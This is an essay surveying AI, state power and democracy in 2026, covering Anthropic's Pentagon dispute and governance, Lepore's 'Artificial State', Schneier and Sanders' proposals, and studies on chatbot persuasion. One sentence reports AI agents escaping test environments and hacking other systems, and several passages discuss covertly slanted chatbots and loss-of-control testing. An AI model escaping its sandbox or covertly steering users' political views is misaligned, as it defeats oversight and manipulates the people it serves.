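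The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build limits into the AI they supply to governments, but under this ruling such a limit could get a developer banned. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any contractor could now be punished for enforcing lawful restrictions the government dislikes. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also called the security rationale a pretext, because Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he formally made it.

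On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains shut out of Defense Department work, though other agencies can still use Claude.

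In principles published in July, OpenAI said that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, limits similar to those Anthropic had insisted on. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that firms should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". If the department accepts these terms from OpenAI, it is hard to see why similar ones made Anthropic a security risk. But much depends on the exact wording and who enforces it, and outsiders can't inspect classified work.

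The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's decision but said it didn't address the bigger problem. The group argued that Congress hasn't passed adequate privacy protections, so Americans' privacy depends on whether a private company is willing to help the government spy on them.

### From transparency to binding tests

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), asks for laws of this kind. He makes four main proposals on state power:

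- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. A legal panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and the ban should ideally cover the police as well as the army.
- Congress should stop agencies from getting round privacy law by buying people's data from private companies and analysing it in bulk.
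- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

The off switch is a clever answer to Davidson and colleagues' worry about a committee that controls an army's AI. A panel that can only stop the weapons has much less power to abuse, although an enemy who captured or hacked the switch could disarm the country. The right to equal AI would help people targeted by a president with automated investigations and lawsuits, but it would be hard to enforce when the government's models are secret, and it would probably send even more paperwork to the courts.

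Amodei also changed his mind about regulating developers. In 2023 and 2024 he thought legislators couldn't know which tests would matter. He cites Anthropic's own safety rules, where requirements that turn out to be nearly useless can take up 95% of the effort. So in 2025 the company supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to gather evidence before stricter rules were written.

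By June he thought the evidence had arrived. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability threatened banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants AI to be regulated like aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

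These tests wouldn't directly address the danger in this part of his January essay, because the four risks don't include a person using AI to seize power. Tests for loss of control might expose some secret loyalties, but nobody would be required to look for them. The power to block models also creates a new danger, since a government could use it against companies it dislikes. Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism, and the events of February gave him good reason to.

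### Fortunes larger than Rockefeller's

Amodei treats concentrated wealth and the use of force as separate dangers. Like Drago and Laine, he worries that ordinary people will lose their influence once the economy no longer depends on them. A few very rich people could then control government policy without a coup.

Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, which reached about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share of today's economy would be about $600 billion, and in January Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion, or 2.3%. Musk has since passed $1 trillion, about 3.3% on the same basis. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, which would create personal fortunes of several trillion dollars.

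The comparison gives a good idea of scale, but it sets a fortune built up over decades against a single year's output. It is also a weak guide to power. When the Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, the new companies' shares rose and made him richer, so a government could evidently defeat the richest man in the country without reducing his wealth.

Amodei is more original on the ties between AI companies and the state. Data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, so the government has a reason to avoid regulating the companies that build them. The companies are also reluctant to criticise the government. He recommends progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

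He also says Anthropic tries to be "a policy actor and not a political one". That claim became harder to defend once the company was paying for much of Public First Action's election campaign. The group promotes AI regulation rather than a party, but it still tries to get particular people elected.

### Who controls Anthropic

In June, Amodei wrote that it isn't safe to trust either governments or companies with full control of AI, and that AI companies need more separation of powers than other firms. Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public show what separation of powers he and his co-founders consider adequate.

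According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity.

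The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can decide. If no majority agrees, the share follows the public's vote. The founders lose this power once the number of them in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

This power has little to do with how much of the company they own. Their ordinary shares amount to roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Amodei's were worth about $24 billion at the closing price on November 19, the first day of trading. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep this power. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that people leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power." The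 filing provides much more clearly for giving away the wealth than for giving away the power.

The founders' special share was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts and finds that the first left control with the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

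The structure therefore protects Anthropic well against investors who want faster profits, but only moderately against its own founders. The employees' role is a real check, but it would weaken if AI replaced most of the staff.

### Are the warnings self-serving?

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that would suit it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar charge, saying that the company wanted to regulate open models out of existence. These charges have some merit. Frightening claims about a product also advertise its power, and rich companies can more easily afford mandatory tests. Such tests could especially burden developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model after releasing it.

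Amodei points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so these laws burden Anthropic and spare small rivals. Opponents have also used the company's warnings against it. A think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of AI when it backed the Defense Department in court, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

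Amodei's refusal in February is better evidence of his sincerity than any essay, though it ended up costing Anthropic little. The contract was worth less than 1% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that the company reported for the first nine months of 2026. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the ban, and investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November. But Amodei couldn't have known this when he refused. If the courts had let Hegseth stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, it could have lost many of its largest customers and partners.

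Anthropic also seems to adjust its tone to its audience, with a milder account for investors than for readers of the essays. Mowshowitz finds that the share filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what the company would sacrifice for safety. This counts against the idea that the warnings are mainly advertising, since a company would be unlikely to tone down its best advertisement when selling shares.

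Amodei's views on slowing down have changed the most. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because rivals and autocracies would carry on. On September 12 he published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mowshowitz, the filing indicates that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Amodei's promise when the shares began trading had no such condition. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure.

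## Lepore, Schneier and Sanders: public debate and government run by machines

Amodei mainly fears that a government will use powerful AI to dominate people. Jill Lepore, who teaches history and law at Harvard, thinks that machines and the companies that own them have already taken over much of democratic life, a process that began long before modern AI. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* came out in August 2026. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are more hopeful. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue that AI will change every part of democracy but that people can still choose whether it concentrates or spreads power.

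### The Artificial State

Lepore defines the Artificial State as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", a phrase Szalai quotes in a New York Times review. Lepore told Scientific American, in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, that people don't consent to this kind of rule and didn't elect the owners of the machines. She considers it partly a fantasy and partly something companies are building now. She told the journalist Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, that the most complete part is the replacement of the public sphere by privately owned platforms.

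According to Kavenna in *The Ghost in the Machine*, Lepore argues that governments and companies increasingly replace democratic deliberation with "prediction by calculation". Suppose a town has to decide where to put a clinic. Residents could argue about it, and some might change their minds. If the council instead chooses the site by estimating from data what residents want, the estimate might be accurate, but residents never get the chance to persuade one another.

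Lepore isn't against technology in general. Kavenna notes that her list of beautiful artificial things includes pianos, foetal heart monitors and digital libraries.

Lepore's definition leaves it somewhat unclear who rules. If a machine carries out its owner's wishes, the owner has the power. She often seems to mean this, for example when she blames a few "merchant princes" (quoted in Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, 2026). But she also objects to people giving up their judgement to machines at all. Breaking up or taxing the companies would weaken the owners, but it wouldn't return any decisions to citizens if governments kept using the same machines.

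### From the census to prediction

According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Lepore traces the idea to the 17th century, when people began to see artificial things as improvements on nature. One of her early examples is René Descartes, who argued in 1646 that animals were in effect automatons. Cummins, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore*, summarises the later history as one in which people were turned into numbers and numbers into data.

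The US government began using tabulating machines for the census in the late 19th century. It gave people Social Security numbers in the 1930s, and later used mainframe computers to process veterans' benefits. Lepore regards these as ordinary developments in modern government that made it easier to pay benefits and track taxes.

Lepore uses opinion polling to show how harmless each step can seem. George Gallup's interviewers used to knock on doors, and pollsters switched to the telephone once enough Americans had one. Today a campaign can estimate voters' opinions from data without asking them. In *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, she says that using the best tools in a campaign isn't a terrible idea, but that data can end up replacing conversations with constituents.

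Lepore also links kinds of state to kinds of knowledge, in an account that Szalai says she calls "very schematic". Monarchies and theocracies relied on religion and mystery, republics rely on facts that citizens can discuss, and the Artificial State relies on data and prediction. Lepore thinks power becomes mysterious again because hardly anyone can check a prediction made by a system they can't inspect.

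Lepore's main inspiration is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous. Drago and Laine similarly worry about governments that no longer need people's work. Lepore worries more about people's judgement, since a government that thinks it can predict what voters want has less reason to ask them. Elections still limit this, because a party that predicts badly can lose.

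### Accident, ideology and science fiction

Lepore thinks the Artificial State came about largely by accident in the 19th and 20th centuries, but that a few men who run huge corporations have pursued it deliberately in the 21st. She traces this change to Silicon Valley's libertarianism, citing the 1996 manifesto "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which rejected government authority over the internet. In an NPR interview, republished by Texas Public Radio as *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, she said that by the 2010s some executives saw themselves as above the nation-state. Her evidence includes the investor Peter Thiel's statement that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible".

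Lepore finds a forerunner in the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to replace politicians. It would have abolished elections and money and given people numbers instead of names. Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, led its Canadian branch. The family connection is weak evidence of Musk's own views, because Haldeman died when Musk was two.

Lepore's other explanation is that technology executives misread the science fiction of their youth. She told Hedges that they treat H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, which she reads as an attack on imperialism, as an instruction manual for conquering planets. Musk has said the book that influenced him most is Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which Lepore reads as an indictment of imperialism and the very rich. Szalai shares her dismay about the decline of the humanities but doubts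 that better reading would solve the problem.

Competition probably explains more about how AI companies behave than their leaders' boyhood reading does. Amodei has published long warnings about AI companies' power, yet Anthropic sells products similar to OpenAI's and spends enormous sums on computing. A company whose leader had read Wells more carefully would still have to keep up with its rivals.

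Lepore comes closer to this explanation when she borrows an argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In one thought experiment, a machine told to make paper clips destroys everything else to make more of them. Chiang replied that modern corporations already pursue their goals this ruthlessly, and that there is no particular reason to expect robots to do so unless such corporations program them. This helps to explain why executives fear such machines, but it doesn't show that the machines would be safe if less ruthless organizations built them. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, though their developers hadn't intended them to.

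Gil Durán makes a much stronger claim about intentions in *The Nerd Reich* (2026). He told Hendrix (2026), in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, that a "cult of apocalyptic billionaires" believes it is destined to end democracy and sees cryptocurrency and AI as its weapons.

### What this kind of history can prove

Lepore's book is a genealogy, a history of where a set of ideas and practices came from. This kind of history is good at showing that people made choices and could have made others. But it can't establish by itself that an early step, such as the census, caused a later one, such as the data centre.

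The historian Steven Mintz (2026), in *History Without a Master Key*, finds that Lepore, across her work, keeps asking who controls knowledge and who gets to decide, but offers no single causal mechanism. He contrasts her with Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory of why nations prosper has obvious weaknesses but is clear enough to test.

Comparing countries is one way to test whether registering people leads to the loss of democracy. Sweden has given residents personal identity numbers since 1947 and Denmark since 1968, and both are among the world's most secure democracies. But in the Netherlands, detailed population registers helped the German occupiers find and deport Jews during the Second World War. The registers made people easier to find in all three countries, and the main difference was who controlled the government.

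Lepore's history also groups together very different technologies. A census tabulator counts people, a social media algorithm chooses what they see, and an AI agent can carry out decisions. The US constitution has always required a census, because seats in the House of Representatives depend on population. *AI as Social Technology* argues that markets, bureaucracies and democracies all have to simplify social life to work on a large scale. An election, for example, reduces a voter's opinions to a mark on a ballot. Reducing people to data therefore doesn't by itself make a government undemocratic. It matters more whether people can correct the data and remove the officials who use it.

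From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income. The government used these estimates to unlawfully demand about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had to prove that they didn't owe the money. This supports Lepore's view that sensible-looking automation can become oppressive. However, the government ran the scheme itself, and the arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet. The government dropped the method after people challenged it in court, and later agreed to give refunds.

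One critic excerpted on Book Marks finds Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* vivid, but thinks she cares more about the intellectual history of machine rule than about the institutions behind it, and that she therefore gives little guidance on how to reverse democratic decline.

### Social media and democratic decline

Lepore considers the political effects of these technologies "almost wholly malign". She told NPR that there is abundant evidence that the technologies have undermined democracy, and that they have done much more damage in healthy democracies than elsewhere.

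The broadest survey of the research partly supports her view. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) examined 496 articles. Digital media was associated with more political participation and knowledge, especially in autocracies and newer democracies. In established democracies, it was more often associated with distrust, populism and polarisation. But most of the articles measured correlations, and people who already distrust politicians may spend more time online.

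Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied this problem in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* by tracking the spread of mobile broadband through 116 countries. As coverage expanded, people's approval of their government fell, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell partly because they learned about corruption. In Europe, populist parties gained votes. Not all of this clearly harms democracy, since voters are supposed to disapprove of a corrupt government.

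Experiments in which people leave social media have found smaller effects. In 2018, Americans who spent four weeks without Facebook became less polarised in their views on policy but knew less about the news. Allcott and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid some of them to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving made little difference to how polarised they were, whether they trusted the election or whether they voted.

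These experiments may miss the most important effects, because someone who quits Facebook still lives in a country where politicians and journalists compete for attention on it. Social media has therefore probably done some damage in established democracies, but "almost wholly malign" is too strong, because it has also helped people take part in politics and find out what their governments are doing.

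### Why Lepore expects a fall

Lepore argues that because people built the Artificial State, and largely by accident, they can take it apart. The Indian Express quotes her calling it "poorly designed and badly built". Her argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology has a fixed course, but unplanned things can be hard to get rid of. For example, a city built around cars can't easily do without them, whether or not anyone intended that.

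Lepore's favourite science fiction story, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), illustrates why a society that depends heavily on a system can't safely switch it off without a replacement ready. In the story, people live in separate underground rooms where a machine provides everything, and they die when it breaks down.

When Lepore wrote the book in the summer of 2025, she thought the Artificial State was still rising. A year later, she told Scientific American that the backlash against data centres felt more like its fall. Nearly all of November's local votes went against the industry, which fits her view. But she writes that nobody should trust historians to make predictions, and Cummins finds the predicted fall "much more of a hope than a certainty".

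Lepore's remedy is for citizens to get better information from reputable journalists and to deliberate face to face. Szalai thinks her picture of democracy "can verge on sentimental", and contrasts it with a busy, badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close. Such a worker may welcome a tool that saves time, which is partly why Schneier and Sanders are more optimistic.

### How AI could spread power

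According to Schneier on Security's *AI Book Review*, Schneier and Sanders treat democracy as an information system that turns people's preferences, values and knowledge of facts into collective decisions. AI can therefore improve or damage it at many points. They say AI's advantages over people are speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and that governments can use these same advantages to discriminate and exploit. Their essay *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* compares AI to fire, which political actors can harness and manipulate.

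In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Schneier and Sanders mention a Brazilian city that passed the first known AI-written law in 2023. The city was Porto Alegre, where councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a rule to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The council approved it unanimously before he revealed that he had used ChatGPT to draft it.

Schneier and Sanders expect AI to let legislators write much more detailed laws. Legislatures often pass vague laws and leave the executive to fill in the details, partly because they lack the staff to write them. If Congress orders factories to keep pollution "reasonable", an agency controlled by the president decides what that means. If AI helps Congress set the actual limits, the president has less discretion. This would be a useful check on the executive, provided legislators understand what they are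 voting for. A lobbyist could also use AI to draft a small clause that benefits one company and slip it into a long bill.

Their best-known example from campaigns is Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar of him answered 8,600 questions from voters on a continuous livestream. He came fifth out of 56 candidates with about 2% of the vote, and the next year he won a seat in Japan's upper house. Few unknown candidates could afford enough staff to answer that many questions. But the established parties can copy the idea, and an avatar's answers may include promises that the candidate never agreed to.

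AI can also help people watch politicians. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation in California, collects state legislators' votes, speeches and donations, and uses AI to look for patterns worth investigating, such as a legislator changing position after a large donation. Reporters then check the leads. This seems a particularly good use because local newspapers have lost many of the journalists who used to do such work.

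*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a review that Schneier republished on his site, Schneier on Security, criticizes the book for cataloguing such tools without evaluating how well they work. The reviewer expects AI-assisted lawmaking to be "the status quo on steroids". Schneier and Sanders partly agree, writing that AI "will tend to concentrate political influence among the powerful elite" unless democracies act to prevent it.

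Whether AI helps weaker groups catch up depends on how they get it. Here is an invented example that measures each side's resources by the number of people it would need to do the same work:

| | Citizens' group | Lobbying firm | Firm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| AI makes every employee ten times as productive | 10 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Everyone gets AI that does the work of ten people | 11 | 110 | 10 to 1 |
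| The firm also buys AI that does the work of 990 more | 11 | 1,100 | 100 to 1 |

Free or cheap AI greatly narrows the gap in the third row, but the firm regains its full advantage by buying more. Extra work may become less useful at some point, since a legislator can read only so many briefings. The citizens' group might then do nearly as well as the firm with far fewer resources.

### Experiments on persuasion

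Lepore's fears and Schneier and Sanders's hopes both depend partly on how well AI can change people's minds. The New York Times' *Political Campaigns Have No Idea What’s About to Hit Them* (2026) reports that several studies have found chatbots more persuasive than people. The strongest evidence is a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and professional canvassers.

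Experiments with real candidates found smaller but still substantial effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points.

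People in these experiments knew they were having a conversation about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

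This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a company could covertly change the public's political views through everyday chatbot use. A likely explanation for the difference is that an open conversation makes people concentrate on the arguments, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet barely notices a political aside. The result also casts doubt on Amodei's fear that AI companions could brainwash most people, though eight weeks with an assistant is very different from years with a trusted companion.

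One point could still matter in a close election. If a slanted chatbot shifted the vote by one point among half the electorate, the overall result would change by half a point and the margin between two candidates by a full point. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point. But an opinion about one economic policy is probably easier to change than a vote for president. A company that slanted a chatbot for millions of people would also risk getting caught, since anyone can question the chatbot and publish its answers.

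Open persuasion is more powerful, but a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot, whereas people in experiments are usually paid to take part. The effects also fade. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. They also found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate, which is bad for public debate even when the AI argues openly and for a good cause.

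### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Many voters now start these conversations themselves. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The New Republic (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude who to vote for. It also describes a man in Baltimore who spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot but needed one hour with Claude's help.

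The covert persuasion experiment is weak evidence about cases like these, because its participants already had a view on the policy and hadn't asked the chatbot for advice on it. Someone who has never heard of the candidates for county judge may accept a chatbot's recommendation. A secretly biased chatbot could therefore have far more influence over obscure contests than over presidential ones.

But the man in Baltimore also shows why Schneier and Sanders could welcome this. Many people don't have 20 hours to study a ballot, so they might vote for a familiar name or skip the lesser offices. A chatbot that explained the choices accurately would give them some of the knowledge well-connected people get from friends in politics.

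The Federal Trade Commission has proposed that a company may be committing consumer fraud if it steers a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives", The New Republic reports. Requiring disclosure is reasonable, but officials would have to decide what counts as ideological, and a government could use such a rule to punish companies for accurate chatbot answers it dislikes. It would be safer to have several independent groups test how chatbots answer questions about candidates from different parties and publish the results.

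### Helping groups find agreement

Good evidence supports the face-to-face deliberation that Lepore recommends. In 2019, researchers at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other issues. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. But bringing people together like this is expensive, and a country can't do it for every decision.

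AI might make deliberation easier. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinions on questions of public policy. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and selected the one with the broadest support. Members then criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

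More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups also tended to agree more afterwards. Successful statements included the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's views. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

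The result is encouraging, though 56% is only a modest preference. The participants exchanged written opinions through the AI instead of arguing directly, so Lepore could reasonably object that they learned less about living with people they disagree with. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Whoever runs the AI could also favour one kind of compromise without the participants noticing.

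Taiwan has used AI in a consultation that affected the law. In 2024, its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. About 450 of the volunteers discussed the problem in small online groups, and AI helped summarise what they said. They supported making platforms responsible for such advertisements, and Taiwan passed a law along these lines within months.

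The subject was fairly easy, because hardly anyone defends fraud. The Taiwanese government also wanted advice and was willing to act on it. A less willing government could collect a million opinions, have AI summarise them and then do what it had already planned. Citizens gain power from a consultation only if officials have to respond to it publicly or put the result to a vote.

### AI built by the public

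Because private companies control most of the AI that people would use for these purposes, Schneier and Sanders want governments to build public models as an alternative. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024), written with Norman Eisen, they argue that a model developed under democratic oversight could serve people whom companies have little reason to serve, and would give citizens something to compare private models with. People could still use private models, just as they can buy books in a town with a public library.

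*Rewiring Democracy* sets out seven principles for democratic AI, which should be broadly capable, widely available, transparent, meaningfully responsive, actively debiased, reasonably secure and nonexploitative. The critical reviewer on Schneier on Security finds several of these too vague and asks what transparency would achieve when even engineers can't explain an AI system's output. Publishing a model's training data lets outsiders check what went into the model, though it doesn't explain each answer.

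Switzerland has built a model of this kind, called Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, and published its weights, training data and code. It performed roughly as well as good open models from 2024, far behind the best private ones. A model like this could summarise a bill or sort comments from a consultation, but it couldn't match a government or company that used frontier AI against its critics. A public developer that wanted to keep up would have to spend enormous sums on computing, and might buy most of it from the same few companies.

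Public ownership would address only part of Lepore's objection. Citizens could vote out the politicians who oversee a public model, which they can't do with a company's owners. But if officials let the model make their decisions, people would still be governed by a machine.

A government could also use a public model for propaganda. Hungary's public broadcasters became mouthpieces for Viktor Orbán's government after it took control of them in 2010, while publicly funded broadcasters in some other countries have stayed fairly independent. To stay independent, a public AI developer would need secure funding and a board that the government couldn't replace. If it also published every version of its models, people could keep the old ones and check whether answers to political questions had changed after an election.
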